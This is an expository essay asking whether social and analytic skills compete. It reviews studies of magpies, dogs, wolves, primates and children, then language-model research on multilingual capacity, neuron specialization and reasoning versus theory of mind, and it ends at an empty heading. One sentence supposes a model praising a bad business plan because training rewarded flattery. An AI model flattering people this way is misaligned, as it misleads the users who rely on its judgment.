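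Bonobos and chimpanzees come closest to showing a trade-off. They separated only about 2 million years ago, and *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* reports that bonobos were better at theory of mind and chimpanzees at using tools and understanding physical causes. Wild chimpanzees use many tools to get food, while bonobos use few and are more tolerant of one another at meals. Each species may therefore have become good at what it needs without one skill limiting the other. Orangutans show the reverse pattern. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo animals and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. Each result comes from a single pair of species, so neither is strong evidence about primates in general.

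### Magpies in large and small groups

Comparing animals of the same species avoids most of the problem of ancestry. In *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness* (2018), Ashton, Ridley and colleagues tested 56 wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds. All four tasks used mozzarella as the reward. In one, the cheese was inside a transparent tube, and the bird had to go around to an open end instead of pecking at the wall. In the others, the bird had to learn which of two shades of blue marked the cheese, learn the reverse after the researchers switched the shades, and remember which of eight wells held the cheese.

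Magpies from larger groups did better on all four tasks, and group size predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Among young birds, group size was not linked to performance 100 days after they left the nest, but it was strongly linked at 200 and 300 days. This suggests that living in a large group helps a young magpie's abilities develop, although only 15 birds were tested at 200 days and 10 at 300. Females with higher scores also raised more young.

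The researchers could not assign magpies to groups, so something other than group size might explain the result. Birds in the same group also share a territory, which makes 56 birds from 14 groups weaker evidence than 56 unrelated birds would be. A rich territory, for example, could support a large group and also feed its young well. Ashton and colleagues found no sign of this. Parents in large groups didn't bring their young more food, and heavier birds didn't score higher. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asks whether the tests measured motivation instead of intelligence, since a bird keener on cheese might do better on every task. But Ashton and colleagues found that birds from large groups spent no more time on the tasks than other birds did.

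Some kinds of social contact don't seem to help magpies' cognitive performance. According to *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, birds in larger groups learned faster, but those that had aggressive encounters with more members of their group did worse. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026), in *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, found that magpies that more often met birds from other groups or other species did no better on cognitive tests.

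### Are the same animals good at both?

Magpies that scored well on one of Ashton and colleagues' four tasks tended to score well on the others, and a single dimension accounted for 64.6 percent of the variance. This resembles the general factor in human intelligence tests, which AI researchers have also looked for in language models. But all four tasks were physical, so the result doesn't show whether magpies that do well on them are also good at understanding other minds.

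In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) gave magpies three physical tasks and a social one, in which the bird watched a person hide cheese in one of eight wells and then searched for it. Thirty-six birds completed all four tasks. The dimension that best summarized their scores accounted for 41 percent of the variance. It correlated at between 0.63 and 0.79 with the physical tasks but at only 0.29 with the social task, which mostly formed a second dimension. The social task's correlations with the three physical tasks were 0.08, 0.08 and −0.06, and none was significant. So the two kinds of skill seemed nearly unrelated in these birds. But remembering where a person hid cheese is a rather limited test of social intelligence, and 36 birds are too few to rule out a modest correlation in either direction.

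The evidence from primates is also mixed, but it doesn't suggest competition. Blackburn and colleagues describe a 2010 reanalysis by Herrmann's team of how scores from their earlier experiment clustered. In chimpanzees, scores for communication clustered with those for judging quantities and causes, while spatial tasks formed a separate cluster. In children, the spatial, physical and social tasks formed three clusters. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* reports a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, across 11 tasks, one of which was social.

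A general factor can also appear because the tasks are too similar. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* explains that several supposedly different tests may all depend on one mechanism, such as learning to associate a cue with food. An animal that learns such associations quickly would then do well on all of them, even without broader intelligence.

### Dogs, wolves and a closed box

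Dogs are the usual example of an animal that has traded independence for social skill. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, but about half of all pairs of species would differ in this way by chance. Wolves are a better comparison because they are closely related to dogs, and the two differ mainly through domestication.

In 2015, Monique Udell gave dogs and wolves two minutes to open a box of food. Eight of 10 wolves succeeded, but only one of 20 dogs did. According to Science News Explores' *Wolves beat dogs at problem-solving test*, the wolves had grown up with people but barely looked at the person nearby, and spent about 90 percent of the time working on the box. When someone encouraged the dogs, they tried for longer and a few more of them opened it, so those few evidently had the ability already.

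Udell's dogs and wolves had lived very different lives, and a pet told "no" whenever it touches the trash can may learn to leave containers alone. *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task* (Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2018) therefore compared 17 dogs and 12 wolves that people had raised in the same way at a research center in Austria. The researchers left each animal alone with a perforated plastic ball full of meat, and on another day with a similar pipe, but the holes were too small to get the meat out. All the wolves tried, but 3 of 17 dogs ignored the ball and 5 of 15 ignored the pipe. Wolves also kept trying for longer.

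The dogs can't have given up to ask for help, because no people were present. Rao and colleagues think the difference comes from how the two animals feed. Wolves fail in at least half of their hunts and would starve if they gave up easily, while dogs mostly scavenge what people throw away. Dogs may therefore look at people once they have lost interest in the task. In *The role of domestication and experience in ‘looking back’ towards humans* (Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues, 2017), animals that persisted less looked at the person sooner and for longer, whether they were dogs or wolves. Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues also warn, in *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?* (2020), against assuming that a dog that looks at a person is asking for help.

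Time spent on an impossible puzzle is also a poor measure of intelligence, since an animal that understood the puzzle would stop. But Rao and colleagues cite experiments in which wolves were also better than dogs at learning to tell objects apart by sight and at applying what they had learned about pulling strings to new arrangements. Persistence may explain part of this difference, though domestication could have reduced some abilities as well.

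Even so, dogs would be an odd example of a trade-off with social skill in general. In other experiments that Rao and colleagues cite, wolves were better than dogs at cooperating with and imitating their own kind. Dogs' unusual attunement to humans, who feed them, is a much narrower skill.

### Children who copy useless steps

In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and 3- and 4-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. Some of the steps they demonstrated did nothing. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied all the steps. When it was transparent and they could see which steps were useless, they tended to skip them. The children copied the useless steps with both boxes.

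Psychologists call this over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that researchers have since found it in adults and in several cultures, but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. In over-imitation, attention to other people seems to override plain evidence, much as it did for some of Asch's students.

*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that over-imitation increases through childhood and into adulthood. If children over-imitated only because they misunderstood the box and assumed that everything an adult does to it must be necessary, they should do it less as they learn more about how things work. Herrmann and colleagues' results also count against a general weakness in causal reasoning, since even younger children did better than chimpanzees on most of the tasks that required a judgment about causes.

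A wish to please doesn't fully explain it either. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children at first copied unkind people as much as kind ones. They favored the kind ones only after learning that there was more than one way to do the task. Children may copy by default when they know only one method, and follow their social preferences once they have a choice.

This default is useful because many human skills include steps whose purpose nobody can see. Bitter cassava, for example, can release cyanide, and people learned to make it safe by grating, soaking and cooking it without knowing about cyanide. A child who reasoned that the soaking was pointless and skipped it could be poisoned. Conventions are similar, since a child can't work out why people clink glasses before drinking by thinking about the glasses.

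Suppose copying a step takes one minute, and skipping a necessary step ruins an hour's work. Copying is the better choice whenever the chance that the step matters is greater than 1 in 60. A learner who is 95 percent sure a step is useless should still copy it, because skipping it would waste an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes. This doesn't justify copying steps that are certainly useless, like those on the transparent box. But a child who copies them by habit wastes only a few seconds, and doesn't have to decide each time whether the adult knows something the child doesn't.

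Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees were more efficient on that box, but their way of learning works well only when the mechanism is visible, and it works badly for skills like preparing cassava. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that some researchers link the absence of over-imitation in other animals to how little their traditions build up over generations, though limits on what those animals can represent might also explain it. Faithful copying isn't enough for technology to improve, because someone also has to try changing the process, for example by leaving out the soaking when preparing cassava.

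## Does a neural network run out of room for both?

Comparing children with chimpanzees can't rule out a capacity limit, because human brains are about three times as large. Researchers who train neural networks can avoid this problem because they choose each network's size and what it learns. The best measurements come from teaching one network many languages. The languages compete for room, but only mildly, and less in larger networks. There is less evidence on social and analytic skills. In large language models, the two rely mostly on different neurons, and experiments that made part of a model specialize in one skill haven't shown much harm to the other.

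### How one network holds many abilities

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the signals from the layer before it by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, and large language models have billions of them. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Nobody reserves some parameters for arithmetic and others for understanding people.

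Because tasks share parameters, an adjustment that helps with one task can change performance on another. Suppose we know how steeply the error on task A rises or falls as each parameter increases, and call these slopes a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Let b₁, b₂, b₃ be the slopes for task B. Training on task A moves each parameter a small step against its slope. If s is the step size, then

change in error on task B ≈ −s × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …)

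If the sum in brackets is positive, practicing A also reduces the error on B, which researchers call transfer. If it is negative, practicing A increases the error on B, which they call interference. If the products cancel out, the sum is zero and practicing A does not change the error on B.

A network can also represent more features of a text than it has neurons, such as whether a character is angry or a number is even. For example, two neurons can represent three features. Their activity is a point on a plane, so each feature can have its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. To read a feature, the network measures how far the point lies in that direction. If one feature is present at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two are cos 120° = −0.5, which the network can discard because they are negative. If two features are present at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5,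 half of what it should. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and it causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together.

Larger networks have more room for such directions. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. So features should interfere with each other less as a network grows.

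If social and analytic skill compete for capacity, a small network trained on both should be worse at each than a network of the same size trained on that skill alone, and the gap should shrink in larger networks. If a network is instead undertrained, it needs more training rather than more parameters, and if its training examples contradict each other, it will make mistakes at any size.

### The curse of multilinguality

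In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues found a loss of this kind and named it the "curse of multilinguality". They trained networks of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested how well each could identify whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Adding more languages after that lowered accuracy in all of them. Overall accuracy was 71.8 percent with 7 languages and 67.7 percent with 100.

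Conneau and colleagues then made the network larger as they added languages. When they widened its layers by 25 percent, a network with 30 languages did as well as the original with 7. Widening them by 50 percent wasn't enough for 100 languages. They attribute this shortfall to giving every network the same vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect much more precisely. They ran 774 training experiments on networks with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To study capacity, they trained networks on up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each, and fitted the formula

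L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Here L is the network's error when it predicts text in one of its languages, K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text in that language. L∞ is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because language isn't perfectly predictable. The term with N is the error from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the error from having too little text. The other letters are constants that Longpre and colleagues estimated from their experiments.

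The exponents φ and ψ describe how the network's error changes with the number of languages. The estimate for φ is 0.11, so with four times as many languages, the error from having too few parameters grows by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 1.16. The estimate for ψ is −0.04, so the error from having too little text is multiplied by 4^−0.04, or about 0.95. Languages therefore compete for parameters, but training on one also helps the network with others.

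Suppose a company wants a new model to cover r times as many languages without getting worse at any of them. Keeping both error terms constant requires

- r^(φ/α) times as many parameters
- r^(ψ/β) times as much text in each language
- r^(1 + ψ/β) times as much text in total

Supporting four times as many languages therefore takes about 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text, which is 32 percent less text per language (2.74/4 ≈ 0.68). Computation grows with parameters times text, so training takes about 3.8 times as much computation. Training four separate models of the original size would take 4 times as much, so the shared model saves little computation but needs far fewer parameters.

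Under a strict capacity limit, every language would need its own share of the parameters. Each of the K languages would get N/K parameters, the error from having too few would be A × (K/N)^α, and φ would equal α. Four times as many languages would then need four times the parameters. The actual factor is 1.4, which implies that languages can share most of the parameters they need.

The penalty for adding languages was also smaller in larger networks, as a capacity limit predicts. The 1.4 in the example implies that α is about 0.45, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides both the error from lack of room and the penalty for adding languages by about 10^0.45, or 2.8.

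Some pairs of languages interfere with each other more than others. Longpre and colleagues compared networks that learned two languages with networks that learned only one. Their score is zero if the two-language network needs exactly twice as much text to become as good at the language being tested, positive if it needs less and negative if it needs more. The average was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, so languages interfered with each other on average. All the networks had 2 billion parameters, so the scores combine competition for parameters with any benefit from the other language's text. Transfer often ran in only one direction, and across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (a correlation of −0.11). Social training could similarly help with analytic tasks even if analytic training didn't help with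 social ones.

### A small network that kept getting worse

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (Rahbar, September 2026) found much larger losses. Rahbar trained a network with only 1.49 million parameters to turn informal spellings into standard ones, such as "tmrw" into "tomorrow". The training data ranged from one to twelve data sets, each in a different language or mixture of languages. The network scored 1 if it got every word right and 0 if it did no better than leaving the text unchanged.

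The average score across ten of the data sets was 0.312 when the network learned one language, peaked at 0.316 with two and fell to 0.191 with twelve, 40 percent below the peak. The score for English fell from 0.384 to 0.088. When Rahbar repeated the experiment while holding the total amount of text constant, the score fell 52 percent.

Rahbar concludes that the languages competed for capacity in one fixed-size model, but acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having too few parameters from that of too little training. Training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens each, or about 2 million tokens. That covers the English text nearly 60 times, but all twelve data sets together only about 7 times. Holding the total amount of text constant doesn't solve this, because each language then gets less text as more are added. Longer training might have recovered some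 of the lost accuracy.

The training examples may also have contradicted each other. The network read one word at a time, apparently with no indication of its language. In an English message, "u" usually means "you", but in Croatian it means "in" and should be left unchanged. No network, however large, can get both right from the letter alone. A sentence of context or a language label would solve the problem without making the network much larger.

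The network did better on Spanish and Italian, which Rahbar left out of the average, when it learned other languages too. It still made more mistakes than it corrected in both, but the Spanish score rose from −0.847 when trained alone to −0.451 with all twelve languages. The training data contained only about 550 Spanish words and 920 Italian words that needed correcting, so examples from other languages probably helped make up for the shortage.

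These results are compatible with those of Longpre and colleagues, whose largest network had more than 5,000 times as many parameters. Rahbar tested only one size, so the study can't show whether the losses would shrink in a larger network. Rahbar does expect a larger one to tolerate more languages.

### Are two skills like two languages?

If we extend the formula in *ATLAS* down to a single language, adding a second one takes about 18 percent more parameters (a factor of 2^0.24). If social and analytic skill shared as much as two typical languages do, any large model could easily learn both. We should be careful with this comparison for a few reasons.

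Languages have much in common because people use them to talk about the same world. A network that learns from French text that Lyon is on the Rhône can use this fact in German. It is less obvious how learning about jealousy would help a network with algebra, but social and analytic skills do share some reasoning, since working out what someone believes also takes logic.

Social and analytic skills also have to work together more often than two languages do. Few sentences mix French and Hindi, but a doctor explaining the odds of an operation to a frightened patient needs both arithmetic and tact. In superposition, features interfere when they occur together, so experiments with languages could underestimate how much social and analytic skills interfere with each other.

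Finally, Longpre and colleagues measured how well networks predict text, which is at best an indirect measure of how well they reason. It also measures ability rather than disposition. A network with enough room for both skills may still generate praise for a bad business plan because its training rewarded flattery.

A direct test would train networks of several sizes on a fixed amount of text, varying how much of it was about people and how much was about mathematics. The following studies offer only indirect evidence, either by examining how social and analytic skills are arranged inside language models or by trying to strengthen them separately.

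### Different neurons for people and for logic

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the neurons responsible for 46 tasks in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Twenty of the tasks were formal (arithmetic, logic and code) and nine were social, such as working out someone's beliefs or emotions. The rest tested language or reasoning about physical objects. Nobody had designed or trained parts of these models to specialize in any of the four domains.

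For each task, Han and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. In one social pair, Ali has just won a competition in one version and lost it in the other, and the model has to identify how he feels. In an arithmetic pair, a single number changes. They measured how much each neuron's activity differed between the two versions and multiplied this by how strongly a small change in that activity would affect the model's answer. They then selected the 0.1 percent of neurons with the largest estimated effect on each task.

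Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 percent of these neurons on average, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0 percent. Random sets of this size would share about 0.1 percent at most, so the domains overlap more than chance would predict, but they still use mostly different neurons.

To check that the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues replaced the activity of those important for one task with their activity on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Disrupting the neurons for formal tasks lowered accuracy by 32.0 points on other formal tasks and 3.0 points on tasks in other domains. For social tasks, the corresponding drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points. The smaller effect on social tasks may mean that naming an emotion and judging someone's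 manners have less in common than addition and subtraction do.

The experiment didn't strengthen any domain, so it can't show whether strengthening one would harm another. But disrupting the social neurons made performance in other domains slightly worse on average, when it should have improved performance if those neurons had been suppressing other kinds of reasoning. In brain scans, by contrast, Jack and colleagues found that thinking about people lowered activity in regions used for thinking about machines.

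Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons protect a model from interference. To predict the end of a detective novel, for example, a model has to process motives, alibis and the path of a bullet at the same time. If the same neurons handled all three, the information could get mixed up, and learning more about motives could damage what the model had learned about bullets. The researchers also examined GPT-2, a much older model that did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. It had separate neurons for language and reasoning, but not for different kinds of reasoning. The separation between kinds of reasoning seems to appear as models become able to solve the problems.

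Separate neurons reduce interference, but they don't rule out a capacity limit. The 0.1 percent figure doesn't measure how much room each skill needs, because Han and colleagues chose that cutoff themselves.

### Where the two kinds of skill overlap

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether a model uses the same parts for two social skills, theory of mind and pragmatics (working out what a speaker means, as when someone says "lovely weather" in a storm). To find the units involved in theory of mind, they compared a model's activity on two kinds of stories. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them while he is out, so he has a false belief about where they are. In the other, a printed bus schedule is out of date, but nobody's beliefs matter.

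The researchers then switched off the selected units, at most 1 percent of the total, in 20 models. The models got worse at both theory of mind and pragmatics, but their scores on basic language tests didn't clearly fall. This fits the idea that the two social skills rely on some of the same units, though the evidence is modest. Switching off the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 on the statistical model's scale, only 0.06 more than switching off the same number of apparently irrelevant units.

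In further tests on some of the models, switching off the theory-of-mind units also made those models worse at keeping track of objects, such as which box contains which item. The effect on solving puzzles by analogy was less consistent. A model may need to keep track of objects to understand people, since it can't work out where Tom will look for his keys without remembering where he left them. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't train the models to be better at either social skill, so they didn't test whether improving one skill weakens another. Their results suggest that at least one non-social ability supports social reasoning, in which case damaging that ability to make room for social skill would also harm social reasoning.

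### Building in a social expert

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) deliberately divided small language models into specialized parts. They made four copies of every layer, called experts, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and general world knowledge. In each layer, a component called a router sends each token to one expert.

Another language model first labeled each sentence in 3,055 worked examples with the expert that should handle it. The researchers trained the experts on these examples, then trained only the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on about 939,000 ordinary examples, and the experts mostly kept their specialties. Scores on two mathematics tests fell sharply when the researchers removed the logic expert and rose slightly when they removed the social expert.

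AlKhamissi and colleagues say that the social expert seems to play a detrimental role in mathematics, but mistakes by the router would explain that slight rise more simply than a trade-off. If the router sometimes sends part of a mathematics problem to the social expert when another expert would handle it better, removing the social expert would help even if its presence doesn't make the other experts worse at mathematics.

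Specialization didn't harm the models overall. On four tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, they did as well as or better than models with the same four-part structure but no assigned specialties. However, these results are weak evidence about a capacity limit, because copying each layer four times gives the model many more parameters, so the social expert doesn't have to take any from the logic expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested only models built from originals with up to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

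### Training a model toward one skill

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, came closest to strengthening one skill and then testing the others. They turned each of three language models (8 to 14 billion parameters) into six specialists, including one for social thinking and one for reasoning. They did this by fine-tuning the model on text from one domain or prompting it to focus on that domain.

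They measured the effect of fine-tuning with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Each specialist's perplexity on new text from its own domain fell by an average of 22 to 40 percent, while its perplexity on general text rose by at most 7 percent. That increase was small partly because the researchers chose versions of each specialist that remained good at general text.

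Their figures also suggest that the specialists helped with one another's domains on average. For LLaMA, a specialist improved on text from its own domain by 13.5 percentage points more than the other specialists did. Since specialists improved on their own domains by an average of at least 21.6 percent, the others must have improved on the same text by at least about 8 percent. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 11 percent for Qwen and close to zero for Phi-4, which shows only that Phi-4's other specialists didn't get worse on average. These averages could still hide harm between two particular domains, such as social thinking and reasoning. Some of the shared benefit may also be superficial, because part of the training text in every domain came from the same language model commenting on the same passages.

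Perplexity can also improve without a gain in skill. A model can learn to assign higher probability to words like "jealous" and "apologized" without getting better at predicting who will apologize.

Sourati and colleagues then tested how well each specialist's internal activity predicted the brain activity of people listening to or reading the same text. Each specialist tended to predict activity better than the others did in the brain regions linked to its own domain. But turning LLaMA into specialists changed how well it predicted activity across the whole brain by only 0.1 percent with prompts and 1.0 percent with fine-tuning. Prompts worked about as well as fine-tuning, although they don't change a model's parameters, so prompting a model to focus on feelings can't use up the room it needs for arithmetic.

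## Are language models that reason better also better at understanding people?

Researchers can compare language models much as psychologists compare people. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. However, the broadest comparisons include almost no social tests, and models trained with more computing power may simply be better at everything. Experiments on a single model are more informative. Researchers can change how much the model reasons, or train it on social situations and then test its mathematics. In these experiments, more reasoning helps a little on most social tests and hurts on some, and social training seems to improve mathematics slightly.

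### A general factor in language models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models. A single general factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in scores. The benchmarks' correlations with this factor, called loadings, ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. If two benchmarks have only the factor in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so even the two with the lowest loadings should correlate at about 0.63.

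The ten benchmarks mostly cover science, mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, and none tests how well a model understands people. The closest is τ-Bench, which tests models in conversation with a user. Its loading was 0.82, but that is weak evidence that social understanding belongs to the same factor, because a model can complete a customer's request without noticing that the customer is upset.

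*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied a similar analysis to 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, and they averaged 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks (general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and science), one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variance. In human intelligence tests, the figure is usually 40 to 60 percent.

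The factor seems to have weakened over time. It accounted for 92 percent of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 77 percent among seven models from the next six months. The share fell to 64 percent after September 2024, but that figure is based on four of the benchmarks and only four models. Krakauer attributes the decline to companies moving away from a shared approach of building ever larger models and starting to specialize, for example in programming or in long chains of reasoning.

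The later models may also just have been more alike in ability. They averaged 80 percent, compared with 59 percent for the earlier group, so they had less room to differ. Suppose that differences in general ability account for 90 percent of the variance on each of five benchmarks and noise accounts for the rest. The benchmarks then correlate at 0.9, and the factor's share is (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5, or 92 percent. If the spread in ability halves while the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69, and the factor's share falls to about 75 percent. A narrower spread in ability could therefore produce a decline close to the one Krakauer found, without any specialization.

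Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. On Krakauer's reading, models gain one ability at the expense of another once we look beneath the factor. But the arithmetic makes an average of about this size nearly unavoidable. The five benchmarks have almost equal loadings, so removing the factor is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders must add up to zero, which means that a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. If K remainders have equal variance and always add up to zero, their average correlation r satisfies

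K + K(K − 1)r = 0, so r = −1/(K − 1)

For five benchmarks, this gives −0.25. By this measure, a student who improves in every subject, but fastest in physics, would seem to be trading history for physics. The remaining correlations do show relative strengths. For example, models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level also tended to be unusually good at science.

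### How models score on social tests

In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models eight multiple-choice tests of social understanding. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models. EmoBench tests understanding of emotions, and TactfulToM tests whether a model can recognize a white lie and the kind intention behind it. Newer models have overtaken all seven, so the scores are useful for comparing these models but not for judging what the best models can do now.

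| Model | Average of eight tests | EmoBench | TactfulToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 74 | 80 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 74 | 70 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 70 | 80 | 47 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 67 | 77 | 53 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 66 | 64 | 56 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 59 | 59 | 47 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 58 | 53 | 46 |

The averages roughly follow general ability. The three Qwen3 models rank in order of size, and DeepSeek-R1 is ahead of GPT-4o, as it is on Krakauer's general factor (100 against 86, on a scale from the weakest model to the strongest). GPT-5 is an exception, because it is newer and stronger overall than o3 but has a lower social average. More than half of that gap comes from TactfulToM, which tests understanding of white lies. GPT-5's score on that test rose from 47 to 65 percent when the researchers prompted it to think step by step.

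A similar jump occurred on SimpleToM, which tests whether a model uses what it knows about people's minds to predict what they will do. GPT-5's score rose from 74 to 99 percent, and o3's from 76 to 97 percent, in a condition that apparently directed the models' attention to the characters' mental states first. The models evidently had the ability to make these predictions but did not always use it.

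Scores also depend heavily on how hard the test is. On an existing social benchmark, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got 87 to 88 percent right. Both scored below 61 percent on ToMBench-Hard, which Wu and colleagues wrote to prevent shortcuts such as matching words between the question and the answers. Human experts scored close to 90 percent on it. A model's social ability could therefore look strong or weak next to its mathematics score, depending on the test.

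### What if more compute improves everything?

Even a strong correlation between reasoning and social understanding would not show that one helps the other, because companies train some models with far more compute (the total amount of calculation) than others, and more compute improves most skills.

To find out whether the two skills go together among models with equal compute, we can calculate a partial correlation, as in the earlier estimate for people with equal verbal ability. Suppose that reasoning and social understanding each correlate at 0.9 with compute and at 0.8 with each other. At a fixed level of compute, their correlation is

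(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9²)) = −0.01/0.19 ≈ −0.05

A correlation of 0.8 can therefore disappear once compute is controlled for. Compute alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the top line of the formula subtracts this from the observed 0.8, leaving −0.01.

The partial correlation depends heavily on the starting figures. It would be about 0.21 if the two skills correlated at 0.85 instead of 0.8, and about −0.32 if they correlated at 0.75. With 19 models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.92, even if we treat the models as independent. Nineteen models are far too few to tell whether the skills rise together, trade off or are unrelated once compute is equal.

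Krakauer ran a related check that removed the effect of release date, since newer models are usually trained with more compute. The factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and the benchmarks still correlated at 0.71 on average. But release date is a crude substitute for compute, because companies often release large and small models on the same day. The five benchmarks also include no social tests, so the check can't show whether social understanding would remain correlated with the rest.

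If the correlation comes entirely from compute, models trained with more compute are better at both skills. In the terms of the Y model, compute budgets then vary more than allocation does. Developers might still have to trade one skill against the other at any given budget, and only the partial correlation or an experiment could show that.

### Does reasoning help a model understand people?

Reasoning models offer a way around the problem of compute. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer can check. Training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, and the model learns to write out a long chain of steps before it responds. Users can switch this reasoning off in some models, so researchers can compare performance with and without it while keeping exactly the same parameters. Two papers from early 2026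 made this comparison and reached opposite conclusions about theory of mind.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found no consistent benefit from reasoning. They tested nine models on three benchmarks. HiToM consists of stories in which people move an object between containers and leave the room, followed by questions such as where Emma thinks Owen thinks the pumpkin is, with up to four levels of belief. ToMATO has questions about what speakers in a conversation think, want or feel. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states but doesn't nest them as deeply. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with reasoning.

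| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 56 → 48 | 71 → 65 | 67 → 73 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 59 → 68 | 73 → 71 | 75 → 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69 → 55 | 78 → 75 | 76 → 80 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 61 → 75 | 82 → 82 | 80 → 82 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 61 → 55 | 82 → 79 | 80 → 80 |

Reasoning helped in every comparison on ToMBench and hurt in every comparison on ToMATO. The differences on HiToM were much larger and went in both directions. On questions with four levels of belief, DeepSeek-R1 got 20 percent right, compared with 61 percent for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation makes social reasoning worse. They argue that a model can check each step in mathematics, but that in an ambiguous social situation more thinking adds noise and may replace a correct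 first impression.

An output limit may be a simpler explanation for the worst results. Gong and colleagues capped each model's output at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, wherever the setting was adjustable. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at that length, so in some cases it may have run out of room before it could answer. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48 to 71 percent. Shorter reasoning may be better, but we would also expect this rise if the model had been failing to finish. The limit might also explain why o3 did worse at its highest reasoning effort (69 percent) than at its lowest (84 percent), if the limit covered o3's hidden reasoning.

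HiToM is also an odd test of social skill, because keeping track of what Emma thinks Owen thinks about a pumpkin is more like solving a logic puzzle than noticing that a friend is hurt. A reasoning model that fails at it has therefore failed at analysis too. Reasoning can also hurt performance on tasks that have nothing to do with people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a text version of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract patterns. Four models did better on the multiple-choice version with their reasoning switched off, apparently because long reasoning led them to consider too many wrong options. When the models had to write their own answers, the results were mixed.

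### The case that reasoning helps

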